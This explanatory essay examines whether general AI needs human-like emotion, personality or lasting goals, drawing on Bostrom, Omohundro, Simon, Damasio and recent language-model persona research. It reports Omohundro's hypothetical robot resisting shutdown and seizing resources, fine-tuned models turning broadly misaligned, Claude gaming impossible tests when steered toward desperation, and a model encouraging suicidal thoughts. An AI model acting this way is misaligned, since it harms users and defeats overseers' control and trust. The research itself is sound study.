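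Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so giving a system a particular goal could still be very hard in practice.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third step. Immanuel Kant held that reason by itself can move people to act. On this kind of view, anyone who fully understood that cruelty is wrong would have some motivation to avoid it, so a sufficiently intelligent agent might be unable to remain cruel.

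Bostrom replies that the objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because an agent could have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or lack some further faculty that a full grasp of morality requires.

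Bostrom replies similarly to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Offered mild pain on Monday or agony on Tuesday, the man chooses the agony and regrets it when Tuesday comes. Bostrom grants that this may be irrational but argues that the man could still be an excellent planner.

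These replies depend on a narrow definition of intelligence. In 2022, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that people who warn about superintelligence use two definitions. These people mean general intelligence when they predict that machines will surpass us, but only skill at finding ways to reach a goal when they say that an intelligent machine could have any goal. Müller and Cannon argued that a general intelligence could also think about whether its goals were worth pursuing.

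This is a fair complaint, but someone can examine a goal without giving it up. A successful fraudster understands that his victims trust him and that nearly everyone thinks fraud is wrong, and he uses this understanding to plan. A follower of Kant could answer that the fraudster doesn't *fully* understand. But if full understanding includes being moved by what one understands, lacking it needn't make him any worse at medicine, engineering or even passing an ethics exam. He could therefore meet premise 3, which judges intelligence by success at tasks.

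A more practical objection is that intelligence and desire affect each other in people. If a drug addict suddenly became much more intelligent, we couldn't assume that the craving would survive. Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests that people might change in this way because they have many competing drives and often no identifiable top goal, so new insight can shift the balance. He contrasts this with a machine that has an explicit top goal. Engineers don't write such a goal into a trained neural network, so its motives, if it has any, might be as mixed and changeable as ours. The orthogonality thesis may still hold, but this objection makes it less useful for predicting how a particular network would change as it became more capable.

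### No human personality doesn't mean no goals

Bostrom's paperclip maker has no human personality, but it has a very strong motive. People who find an emotionless machine reassuring often overlook this combination.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument about where such a motive could lead. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk from the previous year, describes a chess robot that chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. He argued that without careful design, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

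Suppose the chess robot's goal is to play as many games as possible. It plays 20 a day and could run for another year, but its owner plans to switch it off tonight. If it plays as usual, it gets 20 more games. If it spends today disabling the switch and succeeds, it gets 7,280 over the next 364 days. The robot can prefer the second plan without fearing death. Similar calculations favour getting more computing power and keeping its present goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, the robot resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess.

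Bostrom calls the general version instrumental convergence. For a wide range of final goals, an agent has reason to stay in operation, keep its goals, improve its thinking and technology, and acquire resources. Even a modest goal may not limit its use of resources. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep rechecking the count, if it had no better use for its resources.

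Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that takes willpower to resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive. He also describes exceptions. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence, and a latecomer among powerful rivals may find no resources left to take. An agent might even deliberately change its final goals, for instance to value keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it.

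This bears on premise 4. Someone who watched the chess robot guard its switch might call it frightened, greedy or stubborn, although it had only worked out which plan led to more chess. A general system could therefore behave in some human-like ways without human-like emotion, so its behaviour alone would be weak evidence of what was going on inside it.

### Competence without lasting goals

Unlike Omohundro's robot, real chess programs don't resist being turned off. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but never resisted, because it searched only through chess moves in the game in progress. Its search didn't include being turned off or playing later games.

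Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to a system that can predict what happens if someone switches it off, has a motive that extends beyond that moment, and chooses its actions to serve that motive. Generality makes the first condition much more likely, since a system that can handle many real-world tasks probably has information about computers and switches. But it doesn't guarantee the second, because a system could play chess, book flights and diagnose illnesses on request without having a motive that extends beyond each task.

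The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem show how this could work. The questioner supplies a goal and the agent acts on it, then the questioner supplies another. The theorem requires the agent to be competent at a wide range of such goals, but not to have a goal of its own between them. Drexler's services, which have limited tasks and budgets, work in a similar way.

Omohundro tried to close this gap with an argument from rationality. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. An agent that can modify itself has reason to remove such inconsistencies, so he concluded that it would come to act as if it were maximising a single measure of value. But consistency doesn't make an agent care about the distant future. A chess program that prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss is consistent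 even if it takes no account of what happens tomorrow. Bostrom adds that removing every inconsistency may not be worth the effort for an agent that nobody is trying to exploit.

The reply is weaker for long tasks. If someone asks a general system to run a company profitably for five years, the system has to stay in operation that long to do the job. It might pursue that aim without any ambition of its own, and the designers would have to make sure that it still let people stop it. As Branwen argued, buyers may well prefer systems that can act for long periods without supervision. So a general system doesn't need lasting goals, but people will have reasons to give it some.

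### From possible minds to actual ones

Intelligence, personality, emotion, motives and conscious feeling are conceptually independent, in the sense that a full list of what a system can do doesn't logically imply a human temperament or any particular final goal. So a system's intelligence doesn't by itself imply that it must be like us. But this independence doesn't establish premise 4, because something can be necessary in practice without being logically necessary. An airliner needs fuel to cross the Atlantic, even though fuel isn't part of the definition of flight. Emotion, or something that serves the same function, could likewise be necessary in practice for good decisions.

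The conceptual independence of intelligence from personality and motives also does not support the forecast that general systems will lack human-like personalities. Whether they lack them depends on the training method, and language models learn from text by people, who have all five of these things and often write about them.

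## Whether good decisions need emotion

A program with one goal never has to choose what to work on next. A general system has many goals and limited time, so it needs some way to decide which goal comes first and when to drop what it is doing. People seem to rely heavily on emotion for this. Fear makes a cyclist stop talking and brake, and boredom ends a search that is getting nowhere. If only emotion can do this, premise 4 is false, because builders who kept adding goals would eventually have to add emotions too.

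### Emotion as an interrupt

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser listed features of human thinking that computer programs lacked, including emotions and more than one motive at a time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, tried to address these differences in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) by working out what a mind that does roughly one thing at a time would need to serve many goals.

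Simon found that such a mind could manage a good deal without emotion. It could put its goals in a queue and judge one action by several standards, such as whether a dinner is filling, legally obtained and eaten in the proper clothes. It would also need rules for giving up on a task. Simon called two of these rules "impatience" (stop when the time runs out, perhaps taking the best option so far) and "discouragement" (stop when a set of methods has failed). A program can follow both without emotion, using a clock for the first and a list of methods for the second.

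A queue of goals fails when one of them can't wait. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, which keeps checking for urgent needs while the main task continues and sets the task aside when it finds one. He identified this system with emotion. A sudden noise, hunger or a worrying memory can trigger it. The response can range from a startled jump to the elaborate drill that a trained soldier carries out on hearing approaching aircraft.

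MYCIN needed none of this. It worked on one case at a time and waited as long as the doctor took to type an answer. If another patient collapsed, the doctor had to notice and leave the keyboard.

Suppose builders extend MYCIN until it runs a whole ward. Once the program has a second goal, such as ordering supplies, it has to decide what to do first. A queue is enough if there is plenty of time for all the work and each goal joins the queue well before its deadline. But a queue fails if a patient stops breathing while the program is ordering supplies, so the program has to keep checking its other goals while it works.

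Such conflicts become more common as the builders add goals. If each of the other goals independently has a 1% chance of becoming urgent during a task, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten other goals and 63% with a hundred. Checking the goals also takes longer, and at a minute each, a hundred goals would take 100 minutes. The program therefore needs a quick, rough signal of which few goals to check carefully.

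Familiarity reduces the need for interruptions. In another of Simon's examples, an unskilled cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk at the same time. Simon concluded that emotion matters most when urgent needs arise unexpectedly in unfamiliar circumstances. This makes the objection more serious for a general system than for a specialist, because a general system has to handle tasks nobody prepared it for.

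In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky doubted that a machine could be intelligent without any emotions. Another section of the book, *Interruption and Recovery*, describes someone who breaks off from packing a suitcase to fit jewellery into a smaller box. They have to use the same packing skill on the second problem without losing their place in the first.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman developed Simon's theory further. In 1981, he and Monica Croucher argued that any intelligent system with many motives and limited powers would very likely have emotions, because it has to cope with a changing world. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (1991), Beaudoin and Sloman argued that people have several independent sources of motivation, so no single top goal can explain everything they do.

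But Sloman didn't think this made emotion a requirement for intelligence. He compared some emotional states to "thrashing", in which an overloaded computer spends nearly all its time switching between programs. Any computer that can run several programs at once may be liable to thrash, but thrashing doesn't help it run them. Similarly, a system that can interrupt itself may be liable to something like worry, in which the same thought keeps interrupting everything else, but it doesn't need to worry to work well.

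### Intelligent people who decide badly

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to decide well comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes two famous cases. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848 but reportedly couldn't keep a job afterwards. The other patient, known as Elliot or E.V.R., had a brain tumour. After losing tissue in this area, he could no longer plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners.

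*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that E.V.R. got perfect scores on a standard test of flexible thinking, had intact working memory, and solved social problems on paper as well as other people did.

Damasio, who studied him, noticed that such patients also had a reduced ability to express and feel emotion. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996), he proposed that this was why they decided badly. In his account, when a healthy person considers an option, the brain partly recreates the bodily state that accompanied similar past situations, such as a tightening stomach. This state, the somatic marker, labels the option good or bad, so the person can reject many options immediately and reason carefully about the rest. Without markers, all the options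 look about equally good, and the patient has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and error-prone.

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis depends less on the body than its name suggests. The brain can simulate a bodily state without producing it in the body, through what he calls an "as if" loop. A marker can also influence a choice without the person consciously feeling anything.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

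Bechara and Damasio's group designed a card game to measure the problem. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from four decks, without being told that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
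| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks and at first often returned to A and B, but then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group. Healthy players improved with practice, but E.V.R. did no better when Bechara and colleagues retested him, even after six months.

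The group then measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly from arousal. Healthy players began to show a response just before choosing a card from a bad deck. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues reported in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* that the patients had no such response, although they did react after wins and losses.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the same group periodically stopped ten healthy players and six patients to ask what they knew about the game. The healthy players seemed to prefer the good decks, and to sweat when about to choose a bad one, before they could explain why. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The group concluded that unconscious signals guide people before knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those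 signals.

The Iowa group had asked players to tell them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that these questions were too vague. They gave 20 students the same questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Both groups played about equally well. After only 20 cards, most students with the questionnaire already favoured a deck that had been among the best in their own experience. These students identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, probably because some were still exploring. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before they had any conscious hunch was not statistically significant.

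Maia and McClelland offered another explanation for the patients' poor choices. Decks A and B look better at first, and the first $1,250 loss on deck B comes only after a long run of wins. The patients might have learned to prefer these decks and then been unable to switch. The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with the same kind of brain damage then played about as well as healthy people, which is hard to explain if the game requires a signal they lacked.

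In reply, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues argued in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that their theory had always been about emotional signals, whether or not people also had conscious knowledge. They attributed patients' trouble changing course to a missing emotional "stop" signal, and asked why patients who knew the right answer still chose wrongly.

Emotion isn't the only possible explanation. Maia and McClelland (2005) noted that the damaged area also connects directly to the striatum, a deeper brain region that helps select actions. Damage to that connection could stop knowledge from affecting choices, even if bodily signals play no part. They concluded that nobody had disproved somatic markers, but that the evidence could be explained without them.

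Later evidence has left the theory in roughly that position. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment with 96 students in which only the best third showed different bodily responses before good and bad choices. The middle third also learned the game, apparently without this signal. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (*Sweating the small stuff*, 2019) combined 15 studies of healthy people and found a correlation of .22 between anticipatory skin responses and performance, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. Eight studies that compared skin responses between decks showed an even smaller effect (.10). Simonovic and colleagues warned that journals had probably favoured positive results.

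The damaged area clearly helps people turn what they know into sensible choices, but the evidence that it does this by producing emotional signals is much weaker.

Emotion can also make decisions worse. Shiv and his colleagues (2005) predicted that patients with impaired emotions would do better than healthy people at risky but favourable gambles. In their game, a player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid either nothing or $2.50. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so a player who wanted the most money should have bet every time. The patients bet more often than healthy players and ended up with more money.

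### Emotion as a value function

In his November 2025 interview with Patel about AI, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as something like a value function, or adjust one in ways that evolution built in.

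A value function estimates how well things are going before the final outcome is known. Unlike V in Legg and Hutter's measure, it can start from any point along the way and covers only the reward still to come. Sutskever gave the example of chess, where a player who loses a piece can tell that something has gone wrong long before the game ends.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a drug within ten minutes. It arrived on time on 90% of past trips through the east wing and 60% through the west wing. These estimates are enough for it to choose east. Halfway there, it finds the corridor blocked. Only 20% of past trips blocked at that point arrived on time. If turning back still offers a 50% chance, the robot should turn back now, even though it isn't late yet.

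The robot can also learn from the blockage immediately. A common method moves the old estimate a small part of the way towards the new one. If that part is a tenth, the value of going east becomes

0.9 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.9) = 0.83

Without a value function, the robot would have to wait until the delivery succeeded or failed, then adjust every choice it made on the trip in the same direction, including the sensible ones.

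The same method can handle Simon's interruptions. Suppose the robot sees a patient fall, and its designers have assigned 100 points to prompt help and 10 to an on-time delivery. If it finishes the delivery first, it has a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of helping soon enough, for an expected 39 points. If it stops to help, those chances are 40% and 80%, for an expected 84 points. The robot still needs a process that notices the fall, but it can then work out that it should stop without anything resembling alarm.

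Value functions don't have to be emotional in any ordinary sense. Deep Blue scored chess positions with a formula that usually gave a lower score for losing a queen. A system may not need a separate value function at all. Sutskever said that, as far as outsiders could tell, developers trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 by applying the final score to every step that led to it. He also said that a system can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, "just more slowly." He was talking about the efficiency of training, not the speed of decisions in an emergency.

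Patel asked whether a model might pick up something like a value function from pretraining. Sutskever thought it could but didn't consider this certain.

The man who couldn't choose his socks is weak evidence about machines. Sutskever was describing the case from memory, and Damasio's patients, whom the man closely resembles, had reduced emotion rather than none. The man had also relied on emotion all his life before suddenly losing it, while a machine that never had emotion might make decisions in a way that doesn't need it.

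Simon's "impatience" rule would also solve the sock problem. A program that takes the best pair it has found after ten seconds will never spend hours choosing. The financial decisions are harder to fix because they require judging which risks are worth taking, and a time limit provides no way to do that.

### Feeling, function or priorities

Three claims about emotion and decisions are easy to confuse. The first is that good decisions require felt emotions. The second is that they require only functional emotions, meaning internal states that affect behaviour as emotions do, whether or not anyone feels them. The third is that they require only some way to set priorities.

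The research gives almost no support to the claim that good decisions require feeling. Damasio himself wrote that many everyday decisions proceed without feelings. Simon thought the feeling came from bodily arousal after the interruption, and he largely left it out of his theory. No experiment described here removed the feeling while keeping everything else that emotion does, so none could show that the feeling was necessary.

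The case for functional emotions is stronger. Besides giving one task priority, fear lasts for a while and changes what a person notices, remembers and is willing to risk. A single state with all these effects is an efficient way to prepare for danger when there isn't time to think about each effect separately. Sutskever similarly argued that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple. But he doubted that hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people well where food is plentiful. These are reasons to think that functional emotions are useful, and perhaps that evolution was likely to produce them, but not that every good decision-maker must have them.

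The evidence supports only the claim about priorities. Simon's argument shows that a system with many goals and real deadlines must notice urgent needs and be able to set other work aside. Engineers were already building machines that did this. During the Moon landing in July 1969, Apollo 11's guidance computer was overloaded. It restarted several times, dropped less important jobs and kept running the ones needed to land, though nothing in its design resembled fear.

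However, Apollo's engineers had ranked those jobs in advance, and nobody can do that for every situation a general system might meet. Such a system has to estimate for itself how urgent and important an unfamiliar problem is. Its designers might find that this works best with lasting internal states that work much like moods, or that a world model and a good value function are enough. Current evidence doesn't settle which. Even the ARC-AGI-3 games, which GPT-6 Astra learned without preparation, wait for the player to move, so they don't test how a system copes with interruptions.

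This objection therefore doesn't refute Premise 4, but it does show that a general system needs, besides a world model, a way to set priorities in situations nobody ranked beforehand. Builders can't get this just by adding more expert systems, because each one has rules for its own job but none for deciding which job comes first.

People who hold an embodied view of the mind think this answer leaves out where priorities come from. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) argues that living things have values because natural selection eliminated creatures without them. An organism maintains and repairs itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and it experiences this as feeling. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls away by reflex. If the skin is damaged, the pain that follows makes them protect the hand while it heals. On this view, a machine has only its programmers'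 priorities unless it maintains itself as an organism does.

Bruiger's argument is right about the hospital robot, whose designers assigned the 100 points it gets for helping a fallen patient. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low responds to something like one of Simon's bodily needs, but the clean floor matters to its owner, not to the machine. The argument seriously challenges the claim that such a machine has values of its own.

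But premise 4 doesn't require a machine to have its own values. Under premise 1, people judge a system's success, and a system can pursue the priorities people give it very well. A good hospital administrator can decide which ward gets the last bed without being ill herself. But she needs to understand what illness is like for the patients, and that might be harder for a machine without a body to learn. If so, the machine should make worse decisions in cases that depend on pain or exhaustion, and researchers could test this by comparing its choices with experienced nurses' choices.

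## Why language models have human-like characters

The way people build a general system might give it a human-like personality even if it doesn't need one. Language models are the broadest AI systems so far, and they often behave as if they had such a personality. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects examples. When someone asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to reason worse when it did.

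Marks and colleagues at Anthropic attribute emotional language in models to pretraining. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards it, and expressing panic doesn't help a model play Pokémon.

### Predicting what people write

People wrote most of the text used in pretraining, and what people write depends on what they want, believe and feel. Suppose half the letters a company receives come from angry customers, who sign off with "Kind regards" 10% of the time, while other customers do so 90% of the time. A network that can't detect anger has to give "Kind regards" a 50% chance in every letter, so it predicts much less accurately than one that gives 10% for angry customers and 90% for the others. Training therefore favours weights that pick up signs of anger, although nobody has programmed in anything about emotions.

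During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and the robots of science fiction. Marks and colleagues had a base model, meaning one that has had pretraining but no post-training, continue a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague called David to recommend her for a job. In the finished story, David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs information about what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know.

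Cyc's builders had to write such knowledge down by hand. A language model learns it from examples and can use it to draw conclusions about Wellington's sadness, as Cyc could, and also to write the letter he might have sent.

### One character out of many

A base model continues whatever text it is given. If someone types a request for a poem about cats, the model may continue it as if it came from the middle of a data file. Developers therefore format the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, so that the most likely continuation is the assistant's reply. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic produced a rudimentary assistant without changing any weights by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

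According to the persona selection model, post-training then works mainly by selecting and refining one of the characters the network can already simulate. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant and compare the network to an author. A novelist can write about a jealous man without being jealous, and the man's jealousy still determines what the man does next. Similarly, the Assistant's traits can explain a model's behaviour even if the network itself has no such traits. Marks and colleagues don't claim to have invented this idea, which other researchers have discussed since at least 2022.

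Post-training could instead have built the Assistant from scratch. Researchers can check this by examining the network's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces as it processes text. They look for patterns in the activations that go with a particular concept, such as sarcasm. They can then "steer" the network by adding a pattern to its activations and see what changes.

Most patterns in base models carry over to the finished assistants. For example, one pattern is strongly active when the network reads text by sarcastic people, and adding it makes the Assistant sarcastic. In one comparison, under 1% of patterns were specific to the post-trained model. But Marks and colleagues point out that patterns a network learns from scratch during post-training may be harder for people to interpret, so researchers could be missing some.

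Language models make some mistakes that are hard to reconcile with a human-like character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered no, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish also make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, and it is hard to imagine such strings persuading a person.

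Marks and colleagues reply that the network is still portraying a human-like character, but badly, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C may write a chemist who thinks so too. This is plausible for each example, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and its defenders can blame any other behaviour on the network's lack of skill. A better test is to change one narrow habit of the Assistant and see whether the rest of its character changes to match.

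### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions for the interesting answers they produced.

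They also trained a copy on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. According to the persona selection model, this happens because training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

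| Kind of character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

A single flawed program is enough to make a malicious character the most likely explanation, and such a character would also give malicious answers about politics or money. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a lesson, all three characters would probably supply it, so the probabilities barely change. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the idea is too strong.

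In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other topics. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about car maintenance told them to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues then compared the models' activations before and after training. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", had become more active. It is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to realign the model trained on insecure code.

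The effect is less general than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Smaller models can show it with other training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In Nadaf's tests of a 14-billion-weight model, presenting the insecure code as material for a security course didn't reduce misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time with that version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% with the ordinary insecure code.

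Some researchers also doubt that a change of character explains emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the training data. The retrained model's answers tended to be more malicious when the question was closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When the researchers told the original models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They concluded that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data rather than the adoption of a general evil persona.

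Individual models varied widely around that average. The correlation under the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, and in the model with −0.66, the correlation after retraining was about the same. Still, Li and colleagues make a good case that the change doesn't affect every answer equally. A less sweeping change of character would fit their results, since people's bad habits also show more in some situations than in others.

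Whichever explanation is right, training the model on code changed how it answered questions about dictators. An expert system's builders could add a bad rule about antibiotics without affecting its advice on anything else, unless another rule used the result. A language model uses the same weights to write code and to express its character, so training it on code can also change its character.

It is less clear how far developers can separate the new skill from the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. Stopping early would have avoided it in five of the seven training runs where it occurred, while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Nadaf cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero by removing a set of persona-related patterns from the model's activations throughout training, but the model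 then didn't learn the narrow behaviour either.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

The persona selection model also implies that a character's emotions should affect what the Assistant does, not only how it talks. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word itself.

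The researchers computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions. If the activations were only two numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 for the desperate stories and 1 and 2 overall, the "desperate" vector would be 4 and 0. Real vectors are far longer, and the researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

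The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000 in an otherwise identical message.

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

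To test whether the vectors influence the choices rather than only correlate with them, the team added them while the model read about half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77%.

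The most striking results came from programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In one, the model had to write code to add up lists of numbers, and the tests required it to sum the longest list faster than Python's standard method could. But the test lists followed regular patterns, such as 1, 2, 3, 4. The model could pass by checking the first few numbers and then using a formula, which would give wrong answers on other lists. It could also admit that the task was impossible.

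Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they strongly amplified it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, and the model cheated about 65% of the time when they suppressed it and about 10% when they amplified it. The model's written reasoning could look composed even when added desperation had led it to cheat, so its tone isn't a reliable guide to which of these internal states are affecting its work.

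Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they leave open whether any AI system could. They note that, unlike a person, the model has no heartbeat or hormones, and that it uses the same vectors for the emotions of the user, the Assistant and characters in stories. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The team looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and found no convincing evidence of one, though the model may be able to reconstruct such a state from earlier text when needed.

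These experiments show that a system can acquire functional emotions that nobody set out to build. Post-training adjusted these emotions but didn't remove them. It made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before Claude's replies, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The experiments don't settle whether good decisions need emotion, since added desperation made the model's work worse.

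### Measuring and adjusting character

Researchers can find vectors for personality traits in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to make these "persona vectors" from a plain description of a trait. The researcher averages the model's activations over responses that show the trait, then subtracts the average over responses that don't. Developers can then use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait if training has introduced it by accident.

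In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive, and recorded the models' activations while each role answered 240 questions. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the models' default character, the Assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at the Assistant's end of the range, while bards and ghosts were near the other end.

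One of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, was available both before and after post-training. The main differences between characters were nearly identical in the two versions, which supports the idea that post-training selects a character from a range that already exists.

The selection isn't very firm. The models stayed close to the Assistant when coding or answering routine questions, but drifted away in emotional conversations and when pressed about their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by capping the model's activations to keep them within the Assistant's normal range.

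Personality tests are hard to trust as a measure of a language model's character. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes work in which researchers set a model's traits to chosen levels and recovered those levels with a questionnaire. But it also cites evidence that the scores change with the wording of the questions, their order and the preceding conversation. *ActTraitBench* (2026) adds that models often agree with statements that contradict each other.

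Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how much bias affects the models' answers, where bias means a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the question. Their personality questionnaire measured each trait with statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. On a scale from 1 to 5, the estimate of neuroticism is 3 plus half the difference between the two answers, subtracting the second from the first. The estimate of bias is the average of the two answers minus 3.

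| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated neuroticism | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

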